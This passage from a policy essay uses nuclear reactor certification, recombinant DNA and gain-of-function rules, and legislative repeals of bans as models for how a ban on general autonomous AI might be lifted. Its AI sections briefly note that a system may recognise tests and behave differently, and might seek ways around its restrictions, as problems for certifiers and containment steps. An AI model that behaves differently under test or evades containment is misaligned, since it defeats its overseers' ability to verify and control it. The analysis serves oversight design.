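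Nobody has built the NuScale module that the NRC certified, and the company was already replacing it when the NRC certified it. Electricity Forum's *US NRC issues final safety evaluation for NuScale SMR* reports that a group of Utah utilities planned to install twelve modules in Idaho. The utilities later chose a larger version and cancelled the project in November 2023. NuScale obtained a standard design approval for a 77-megawatt module in May 2025.

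### The AP1000 and changes after approval

Westinghouse's AP1000, a much larger reactor, was built, but only after the company had changed the certified design. The NRC certified the original design on 27 January 2006 (NRC 2007). Westinghouse applied in 2007 to amend the certification, and the NRC approved the amendments at the end of 2011. They included a redesigned shield building, partly to meet a new requirement on aircraft impacts.

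The NRC reviewed the amendments while it was considering the Vogtle licence application, so the licence reviewers were working from a design that was still changing. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, opponents petitioned the agency to suspend its licensing decisions. The agency went ahead with them, and the opponents went to court.

Finality protects a design against new objections, but the developer may want to change the design. NRC rules therefore sort the information about a certified design into tiers. Changes to the most important tier need the agency's approval, while a licence holder can make many lesser changes after checking them against set criteria. The NRC has proposed a numerical test for operating reactors. According to the ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), an operator could use the risk assessment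 to justify a change without prior approval only if the change added less than one in two million to the yearly chance of core damage and met other conditions.

### Changes since 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), directs the NRC to rewrite its regulations so that it decides on an application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, less than half the time the technical review of NuScale's design took. Time stops counting toward the deadline only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadline by capping the fees it may recover. A late decision costs the agency money but does not give the applicant a licence, so the reactor remains prohibited unless the NRC approves it.

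The order also requires the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. If the agency approves a design, the public can't tell whether it found the risk to be low or authorised the design because it judged the benefits to be worth the risk.

The ACRS must shrink to the minimum its statute requires and focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues, and the NRC published a rule on 17 November 2026 to carry this out. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee, which has had nine members over the past year, could fall to seven. It would no longer automatically review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. It would also lose the right to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant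 adverse comments by 17 December. Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026) reports that the House has also passed a bill to change the committee's role, but the Senate has yet to take up the bill.

Two other changes make certification more valuable to applicants. The NRC has extended the life of a certification from 15 years to 40. Its new rules for contested hearings also generally put licence applications that use a certified design on a faster track than those that don't (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

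Part 53 is a separate, optional set of rules for reactors of any technology. It relies more on safety outcomes and less on detailed requirements written for water-cooled plants. The NRC amended it in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), but the agency has not yet received an application under it, according to an investment newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). So nobody knows yet whether more flexible rules will speed up decisions, or only move the argument from whether a design meets a requirement to what the requirement should be.

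### The dispute over the reforms

The executive order notes that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It blames an agency that guards against remote risks without weighing the harm caused by delay, and that earns more in fees the longer a review takes. Supporters of the ACRS rule say the committee was repeating work the staff had already done. Gayed cites an NRC estimate that the rule would save 87.5 hours of review per licence renewal. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has endorsed the rule.

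The six years it took to certify NuScale's design support the complaint about regulatory delay, but the small number of completed reactors is weaker evidence. Vogtle Unit 3 took another decade to finish after it was licensed in 2012, so faster licensing would have removed only part of the wait. The utilities behind NuScale's first project cancelled it after the NRC had certified the design.

Critics of the reforms worry that the NRC is losing the capacity to check applicants' claims. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell on the agency's recent departures: "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. An October 2026 rule also lets applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments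 have authorised. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still conduct its own reviews and applicants must meet the same requirements.

The ACRS's letter of July 2026 is an example of what independent review can add. The committee supported the NRC's proposed overhaul but warned that the breadth and speed of the changes could introduce contradictions. It also objected to draft guidance under which any design that complied with the older licensing rules would automatically count as having enough layers of protection. It accepted this for large water-cooled reactors but wrote that, for novel designs, safeguards drawn from experience with the older technology "may not be obviously sufficient".

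A committee restricted to novel issues could still have written this letter. But under the new rule, the Commission would have more say over which other questions the committee considers. That matters most when the committee sees a danger that the Commission has overlooked or prefers not to discuss.

### How far the model fits AI

Reactor review depends on a list of things that can go wrong. The draft guidance that the ACRS examined would generally not require applicants to analyse accidents whose initiating event occurs less than once in a million years of operation. Decades of operating records and well-understood physics make it possible to estimate such frequencies, though the estimates are still uncertain. General autonomous AI has no such record and no agreed list of failures. If a certifier required a probabilistic risk assessment today, it could not check the resulting numbers as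 the NRC checked NuScale's.

Testing is also less informative for an AI system than for a reactor, because an AI system, unlike a valve, may recognise a test and behave differently. This would undermine the NRC's method of certifying most of a design and leaving a few questions for later. The NRC could defer the question of NuScale's steam generators because the problem was confined to one part of the plant. Doubt about whether an AI system behaves honestly under test would affect nearly every other test result, so the certifier would have to resolve it first.

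Finality would also need to be much narrower. A certifier can check that a developer is running the approved model more easily than an inspector can check thousands of welds, because software can be compared exactly. But retraining or new tools can put a finding out of date, so a 40-year term would make no sense. An approval should cover one version in a stated setting, and the rules should specify which changes end it. The NRC can let operators make small changes without approval because it has a measure of added risk. An AI certifier without such a measure would have to require approval for more changes.

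Separate approvals for design, construction and operation would also work well for AI, but the main check has to come earlier. The NRC can wait until a reactor is built to make its last finding, because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. A trained model may be dangerous even before its release, so the certifier would need to approve the training plan before training began, then check the trained system against that plan before it ran with any real autonomy. Approval for public release would come after that.

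A standing committee of outside experts would also be useful if it could choose its own questions and publish its letter before the authorising body voted. The NuScale review suggests that such a committee can pursue problems that a large professional staff has not settled. Its members would need to have no stake in the applicant, and such people may be harder to find in AI than in nuclear engineering.

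Applicants could pay for the review, as they do at the NRC. Developers that spend billions on training can afford it, and the certifier could hire experts without waiting for Congress to fund each application. Hourly fees would reward the certifier for working slowly, and a cap on fees would encourage it to stop before it had answered every question. A fixed fee for each stage, with extra charges only when the applicant changes the system or submits incomplete evidence, would reduce both problems. The fee should also fund outside critics of the review, which the NRC's fees do not. The certifier would still have to do the review itself, even if it is short of staff and tempted to delegate the work to the applicant.

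## Relaxing restrictions step by step: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

The NRC approves one reactor design at a time. In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, had to decide how to loosen restrictions on a whole field, and it did so in steps over several years.

### How scientists ended their own moratorium

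Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. By 1973 some of the scientists using the technique worried that bacteria carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by the NIH official Talbot, quotes the letter's conditions for resuming them. Scientists were to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better, or "until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

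The "or" mattered because scientists could meet the second condition without knowing how dangerous the organisms were. The letter didn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

In practice, about 150 scientists decided for themselves whether the moratorium could end, at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), who was NIH director when the agency wrote its rules, describes the votes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a show of hands on whether "the pause is over" and work should proceed with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. On the last day, Berg called a vote on a provisional statement that the participants had been amending all morning. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted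 against the statement, including James Watson, who had wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions.

In an open letter, the activist group Science for the People asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed it. The participants also lacked some of the relevant expertise. When a British bacteriologist asked which members of one panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, the panelists admitted that they probably had too little experience.

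Fredrickson points out that the answers would have to come from experiments the scientists considered too dangerous to do. Containment offered a way to do them anyway.

### The 1976 guidelines

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted its statement as interim rules. The committee then spent more than a year writing detailed guidelines, which NIH (1976) issued on 23 June 1976.

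The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept air flowing into the laboratory rather than out of it. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

They also defined three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Developers had to submit survival data to NIH, and the RAC had to approve the weakened strain. EK2 required that no more than about one in 100 million cells survive or pass on the inserted DNA under natural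 conditions.

The guidelines then assigned a combination of levels to each kind of experiment. A researcher cloning random pieces of primate DNA could use a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host or a P3 laboratory with the weaker EK3 host. The guidelines forbade some experiments, including those that used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or genes for potent toxins. NIH's draft environmental impact statement also records a ban on deliberately releasing the organisms into the environment.

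### The 1978 revision and the polyoma experiment

Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. At a second workshop in Ascot, England, in January 1978, virologists concluded that viral DNA cloned in K-12 was generally no more dangerous than the virus it came from.

NIH published a proposed revision in July 1978, with a "decision document" that explained each change and why it had rejected others. It mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people, allowed 60 days for comment and received 170 responses. The general counsel of NIH's parent department chaired a public hearing. The final version, issued on 22 December, lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those with the lowest potential hazard. It came almost four years after the Asilomar conference and was,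 according to Fredrickson, the first substantive relaxation of the agreements made there.

The RAC had begun with 14 members, all scientists. The revision gave it 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also required each local biosafety committee, which oversaw research at one institution, to have at least two members from outside that institution.

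Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran the best-known experimental test. They chose polyoma because it infects mice so readily that even a slight infection would be detectable. In a P4 laboratory, they inserted polyoma DNA into K-12 bacteria and into phages (viruses that infect bacteria), then tested whether the altered bacteria and phages could infect mice. For comparison, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) measured the effect of bare viral DNA. When injected, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice.

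In the phage experiments, Chan and colleagues found that material with a single copy of the viral DNA never infected mice. Material with two joined copies infected mice when injected, but it was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus. None of the material infected mice when given by mouth.

The experiment was close to a worst-case test, because the inserted DNA came from a virus already known to infect the test animal. It was good evidence against the fear that bacteria would spread tumour viruses, although the result with two copies showed that infection was not impossible. It did not address other dangers, such as a bacterium that produced a harmful protein. Israel and colleagues' paper appeared three months after the 1978 revision, so NIH seems to have relied mainly on expert consensus for its first large relaxation. The published experiments then supported later relaxations.

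### How the later steps worked

The 1978 revision included a procedure for further changes to the rules, which anyone could propose. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, and the committee heard comments in public and voted on a recommendation. An NIH official then made the final decision and published it. The committee's recommendation was thus close to a finding, and the official's decision was the authorisation. NIH changed the guidelines this way 13 times by August 1982, about once every three months. It exempted many more classes of experiment, lowered containment for others and required prior approval less often.

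The RAC also considered individual cases. Experiments with more than ten litres of culture needed special approval, and companies applied for it so that they could produce human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. The committee recommended approval, and NIH gave it.

In 1982 the RAC rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the group working on the revision, had drafted an alternative. The guidelines remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding even as the requirements shrank. An exemption removes one class of experiment from the rules but leaves the committee, the reporting duties and the power to restore a requirement. Making the guidelines voluntary would also have given up that power.

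Each step was therefore small, and the RAC never had to find that recombinant DNA as a whole was safe. NIH could reverse a step by restoring a requirement if an experiment went badly. But it could not have recalled an organism that had established itself in the wild, so the scheme depended on weakened bacteria and the ban on deliberate release.

NIH eventually reduced the committee's role too. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) describes an earlier proposal to abolish the RAC and leave approval of human gene-transfer experiments to the Food and Drug Administration, which had statutory authority over them. NIH (1996) then proposed instead to keep the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15.

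### Objections to the NIH model

NIH funded the research it regulated, so strict rules would slow its own programme. Publishing its reasons and holding a hearing chaired by an outsider made a bad decision harder to hide, but NIH still made the decision. Members from other fields were a minority on the RAC, so scientists were still judging their own field.

The best reply to the complaint about self-judgement comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the problem. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and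 the council adopted their report in February 1977. People with no career in the field thus came close to NIH's own conclusion, although they depended on expert witnesses and were considering rules that NIH had already written.

Defenders of the guidelines also cite the safety record. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. Fredrickson knew of no such harm by 1991 either, but he thinks such hindsight should not count when judging Asilomar. He is right, because a harmless technology would have produced the same record under any rules or none. The record suggests that loosening the rules was correct, but also that the early restrictions were stricter than necessary.

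The gap in coverage is harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later adopted them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have covered private industry, but none reached the floor of either chamber. NIH added a voluntary scheme for companies in 1980, and 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees by 1983. Some towns and two states made the guidelines mandatory, but elsewhere NIH could do nothing about a company that took no federal money and ignored the guidelines.

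Because no statute set the rules, NIH could revise them every few months, which Congress could hardly have done. But Congress could have required compliance by law and left the details to NIH.

### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or infect a new host. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories and a dispute over publishing experiments on H5N1 bird flu, the US government paused new funding for these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, made recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing individual projects, and NIH lifted the pause.

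That pause ended in a single step. Reviewers would examine risky projects one by one, but no sequence of experiments would gradually show whether the restrictions were needed. Rowe and Martin could test whether K-12 would spread a virus because they were investigating an unwanted side effect. In gain-of-function research, the dangerous property is often the researcher's goal, so a successful experiment may create the hazard. A long record without accidents would show that laboratories had contained the viruses, but not that the viruses were harmless.

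The disagreement therefore continued, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which some suspect began in a laboratory, made it much more intense. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, 40 projects suspended that year were to remain suspended under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

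### The current policy

The current rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if they could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's effect and recreating an extinct pathogen. NIH's *Announcement* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

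Projects that could have such an outcome may receive funding after review by a new independent body. The reviewers must confirm that a project does not fall under the prohibition, and they should normally finish within 90 days. The funding agency makes the final decision. The body, which can include government officials, must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but the policy does not require it to debate them in open meetings as the RAC did.

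According to a footnote, a project's potential medical benefits should be weighed against its potential harm. Whether an experiment counts as "dangerous" may therefore depend partly on how useful the reviewers think it is, which mixes the finding of danger with the decision to authorise the work. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters in an article carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too lenient or too strict in practice. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the case-by-case review because no list can cover everything researchers might try. Experts cited in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

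The 2025 suspension lasts until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review process. As with the pause in the American AI bill, these conditions concern the regulator's readiness rather than the safety of the research. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, but missing the deadline would only prolong the suspension.

The policy also acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. NIH had the same gap in its authority in 1976.

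NIH is preparing to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed on 19 October, proposes to cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, while reducing the requirements for low-risk research. The draft would apply to all research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project.

### Whether AI offers comparable steps

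NIH could loosen its rules in steps because experiments fell into classes with different hazards, and because it could contain the riskier ones while it learned about them. It could also rely on test results, since K-12 bacteria that survived poorly in tests would survive poorly after an escape. Evidence from a P4 laboratory could therefore justify work in a P2 laboratory.

A certifier could design similar steps for general autonomous AI. Developers might first run a system on isolated computers, then let it do short tasks with a few approved tools, and only later allow longer tasks, more copies or access to the internet. The equivalent of a weakened bacterium would be a system that cannot run without special hardware or a key that its operator controls. The operator can reverse all of these steps as long as it controls every copy, so publishing the weights could not be one of them.

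However, the evidence from each step would be weaker than it was for K-12. Unlike a bacterium that depends on a nutrient, a capable AI system might look for ways around its restrictions. It may also recognise a test, so good behaviour on an isolated computer is weak evidence of what it would do with internet access. There is no established measure for AI comparable to EK2's survival limit.

General autonomous AI also resembles gain-of-function research because the abilities that make it useful are largely the ones that make it dangerous. Exempting whole classes of systems would work best for tool AI, which a ban of Aguirre's kind already permits. A certifier could learn something by gradually giving such tools more autonomy. The step to general autonomous AI would still be much larger than any the RAC took, and would need its own finding even if every earlier step had gone well.

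## Legislatures and the final permission

NIH could relax its guidelines without asking Congress because they were not a statute. A ban on general autonomous AI would probably be a statute, and an agency could lift it only if the statute gave it that power. Legislators could keep the final decision and take expert advice before voting. They could instead write the exit criteria into law and let an agency decide whether they are met, as Congress lets the NRC decide whether to license reactors. Or they could let an agency find that the ban may end, but give the legislature a fixed time to block that finding. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leaves decisions about its permanent ban to Congress and decisions about other advanced systems to a new department.

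### Parliament votes, then a regulator licenses

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or after fertilisation, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

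British law forbids clinics from implanting eggs or embryos with altered DNA. In 2008 Parliament kept this prohibition but let ministers make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. They could do so only through regulations that both Houses had approved, and any other kind of exception would have needed a new Act.

The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), convened a panel of scientists that reported three times between 2011 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, which is weaker than finding them safe, and asked for more experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, considered the ethics in 2012 and concluded that families could ethically use the techniques if research showed them to be safe and effective enough. According to BioNews' *House of Lords gives green light to mitochondrial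 donation*, Earl Howe, the minister who opened the Lords debate, discussed the three scientific reviews. Speakers in both Houses cited the Nuffield Council's review.

The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 17 December 2014, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* (2015). The Commons approved them by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015. The Society of Biology's *Society supports vote to introduce mitochondrial DNA transfer* (2015) describes this as a free vote, in which parties did not tell their members how to vote. Three weeks later Lord Deben asked the Lords to block the regulations, raising concerns about safety and about compliance with European and domestic law, according to UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015). His motion lost by 280 votes to 48.

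Parliament took less than ten weeks, partly because members could only accept or reject the text and the Commons debated it for 90 minutes.

After the votes, a clinic still needed a licence, and the HFEA's approval for each case, before it could treat a patient. When Parliament voted, scientists had not finished some of the experiments that the panel wanted, so the HFEA waited for a fourth expert review before it began accepting applications in December 2016. A clinic in Newcastle received its licence in 2017. In July 2025 its doctors reported eight births to seven women. The babies were healthy, though tests found low levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA in some. The doctors will follow the children for years.

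Parliament decided whether Britain should allow the treatment, and the regulator decided when the evidence was good enough to treat a particular patient. An AI statute could divide the work the same way. It could also list the exceptions a later government may make, such as a closely supervised system for medical research, instead of leaving them open as the MIRI draft treaty does.

### California's finding that nobody has made

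In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants. Under the California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019), the ban lasts until the state's Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated technology exists for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved the technology. The disposal site doesn't have to exist yet.

After making a positive finding, the commission must send it to the legislature with its reasons and wait 100 legislative days before the ban can end. During that time, either house can reject the finding by a majority of its members, but it must give its reasons and, as far as possible, tell the commission how to correct the finding. The commission then reconsiders. If it reaches the same conclusion, it can start approving plants after another 100 legislative days, unless both houses pass a statute that voids the finding.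 The commission must also report at least six months before the legislature's final adjournment, so it can't avoid review by submitting a finding at the end of a term.

Nobody has ever used this procedure. *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, notes that neither the commission nor the NRC has found that a disposal technology exists. Federal law required the government to start taking waste from power plants by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but technical, legal and managerial problems overwhelmed the programme. California's commission can't do anything about this, and the ban has lasted fifty years. An AI ban would have the same weakness if ending it required approval from a foreign government or an institution that didn't yet exist.

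The choice of waste as the criterion also mattered in court. When the utility PG&E challenged the ban, the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because the state had acted on economic grounds. Only the federal government may regulate reactor safety, but a state may act on the concern that nobody knows what waste disposal will cost. Legislators might therefore choose a criterion for ending a ban because it falls within their powers, even if many of their voters care more about something else.

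California's nuclear moratorium seems to have discouraged the state from studying what it was giving up. Assemblymember Lisa Calderon says the state's energy agencies left nuclear power out of their 2021 modelling because of the moratorium. Her bill, AB 2647, originally exempted reactors with NRC-licensed designs. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that it became a study bill days before its first committee hearing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on nuclear power assessment in September, according to Newsroom America (2026). An AI statute could avoid this problem by requiring the certifier to report every few years on the state of the evidence and what is lost by waiting, even when no one has applied to lift the ban.

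### How other states ended their bans

Fourteen states have restricted new nuclear plants, and almost half of them have lifted the restrictions in the past decade, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. Many of the bans allowed new plants only once there was a way to dispose of nuclear waste, as California's does. Legislators in Wisconsin, Kentucky and Illinois ended their bans although that condition had not been met.

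A 1983 Wisconsin law required regulators to find, before approving a new nuclear plant, that a facility was available with room for all the high-level waste from the state's nuclear plants and that the new plant would benefit ratepayers economically. The legislature repealed both requirements in 2016, leaving the general test that applies to any large power plant, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2015 Wisconsin Act 344*. The state Senate voted 23 to 9 for the repeal, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 384* (2015).

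Kentucky rewrote its condition, a 1984 requirement for a federally approved method of "permanent and terminal disposal" of nuclear waste. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to nuclear power*, signed in March 2017, instead requires an approved plan for storage, which legislators defined as keeping the waste while intending to recover it later. They also dropped a requirement that the cost of disposal be reasonably certain. The same act required state agencies to check whether their rules took full account of the costs and environmental effects of nuclear plants, but the agencies' report wasn't due until December, after the ban had ended.

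Illinois banned new nuclear plants in 1987. State officials could lift the ban by finding that the federal government had approved a technology for disposing of nuclear waste, and legislators could approve an individual plant by statute, as the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3604* (2025) shows. In August 2023 Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed a bill to end the ban because he feared that large reactors would cost ratepayers too much. Later that year he signed a compromise that allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts. NPR Illinois (2023) reported that a study and new state rules would come first.

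The legislature didn't wait for the first stage of this apparently staged lifting. Developers could start building small reactors on 1 January 2026, but legislators had already voted on 30 October 2025 to allow large ones too, and Pritzker signed that bill on 8 January 2026. No one had yet learned anything from building a small reactor in Illinois under the new rules. Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026) describes the bill as a package intended to lower energy costs and strengthen the grid. A legislature that writes stages into a statute can't force a later one to pause between them.

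New Jersey followed in April 2026. Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) reports that the state's old law required a federally approved disposal method and the new one accepts storage that complies with NRC rules.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that Kevin Petersen, who sponsored the Wisconsin repeal, said the lack of a federal repository no longer mattered because plants were widely using dry storage, which keeps used fuel in sealed casks on site. The old criterion may have become outdated, and legislators are entitled to replace it. But someone must guard and maintain dry storage, so it is not permanent disposal, and no certifier had to find that it solved the original problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes the recent repeals to rising electricity demand, climate goals and hopes for economic development. Those are reasons to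 want nuclear power more, and pressure to lift an AI ban would probably grow for similar reasons, whatever the evidence on safety.

Even if these repeals were mistakes, they were fairly safe, because new reactors still need an NRC licence. Congress could add a similar safeguard to an AI ban by putting the licensing requirement in a separate law that would stay in force if the ban were repealed.

### What Congress can and cannot reserve for itself

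Congress could not copy California's one-house resolution. American immigration law once allowed either house to overturn the Attorney General's decision to let a deportable person stay. In 1975, the House of Representatives overturned such a decision for Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House had in effect made law, which the Constitution requires both houses to pass and present to the president. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that without such vetoes Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or give up control over the powers it delegates.

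The Court removed the House's veto but left the Attorney General's power in place. If Congress let a department lift an AI ban subject to a one-house veto, a court might likewise strike down the veto and leave the department free to lift the ban alone. Congress could prevent this by stating that the department may lift the ban only if the veto is valid.

Congress may still require a department to report its finding and wait before lifting the ban. In that time, both houses can pass a joint resolution to block the department, but the president can veto the resolution and probably would if the president's own department wanted to lift the ban. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 senators could protect the department's decision.

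The better option is to reverse the default, so that the ban continues until both houses pass, and the president signs, a law approving the certifier's finding. This is constitutional because it is ordinary legislation, and either house could keep the ban in place by refusing to pass the law. However, a committee chair could also keep it in place by never scheduling a vote. Congress can set a fast track, with a deadline for the vote and no amendments, as it did for Yucca Mountain, where it overrode Nevada's objection in 2002. But each house can change its own rules, so even a fast track can't guarantee a vote.

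A statute that lets an agency make the whole decision faces a different limit, the major questions doctrine. Courts expect clear authority from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a broad reading of the Environmental Protection Agency's power to move electricity generation away from coal.

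That case was about stricter regulation, but loosening regulation can raise the same problem. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), which helped shape the doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission had used its power to "modify" a requirement that long-distance telephone companies file their prices to excuse every company except the dominant one. The Court held that "modify" covered only moderate changes. A department with power to "adjust" a compute threshold might therefore lose in court if it raised the threshold so far that the ban no longer stopped anyone. The statute should name the body that can end the ban, the finding it must make first, and whether it can lift the ban for all systems or only for the one it has examined.

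### Who should have the last word

Supporters of a final vote in the legislature argue that lifting the ban would impose a risk on everyone, and that voters can remove legislators but not the members of an expert panel. They can add that a law passed after open debate is easier for the losing side to accept than an agency's decision.

The state repeals are a good reason for doubt. Legislators voted mainly on energy policy, and an AI vote could likewise depend on jobs, share prices or rivalry with China. A national legislature also answers only to its own voters, while a dangerous system could harm people anywhere. This objection supports requiring a published finding before legislators vote, but it doesn't rule out giving them a vote. Congress could repeal that requirement along with the ban, though it would have to do so openly.

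The argument for leaving the decision to an agency is that its staff can assess technical evidence, its leaders don't face election, and it can act faster than a legislature. But those leaders are less protected from political pressure than they seem, as President Trump's order to the NRC showed. The British case also suggests that a legislature may add little delay. The expert reviews took more than three years, the parliamentary vote took less than ten weeks, and the HFEA took nearly two more years to start accepting applications. Congress is often much slower than Parliament, but a few months' delay would matter little after a ban that had lasted for years.

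Stopping a system that turns out to be dangerous is far more urgent than lifting the ban. Congress could therefore require its own approval to lift the ban but let the agency reimpose it and stop a project immediately, without a vote. Developers could still challenge the agency's order in court.

### Measuring public consent

A legislature's vote is only indirect evidence that the public agrees. Some states also require a direct vote on new nuclear plants. Oregon allows a new plant only if there is a federal waste repository and voters statewide approve, according to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a page from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. Massachusetts also requires voter approval, among other conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Requiring both a safety finding and a public vote to end an AI ban would keep the question of safety separate from whether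 people want the technology.

A referendum gives a clear answer but can't attach conditions, and people may vote on something other than the question asked. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the plant. In a vote on AI, developers would have far more money to campaign with than their opponents. Legislators can also take the voters' veto away. Montana's voters gave themselves a veto over new nuclear plants in 1978, and the legislature repealed it in 2021.

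A citizens' assembly gives a small group of randomly chosen people time to hear evidence and question experts. Ireland used one before it lifted its constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended change in 2017. A parliamentary committee then studied the proposal, and 66% of voters approved the repeal in May 2018. But an assembly's support doesn't prove that the wider public agrees. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, although the government had changed that assembly's wording. Organisers can also steer an assembly through their choice of experts, which is a serious risk in AI because many of the experts work for developers.

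Pollsters can cheaply repeat a poll in many countries to show whether support is stable. But respondents may never have thought about the subject, and small changes in wording can change the result. The HFEA's 2012 consultation on mitochondrial donation combined several methods, including a representative survey, discussion workshops and an open questionnaire. People who chose to fill in the questionnaire were more hostile to the technique than those in the survey or the workshops. An official free to choose among these results afterwards could report whichever level of consent suited the government. An AI statute that requires public consent should therefore fix the method, the wording and the required level of support in advance.

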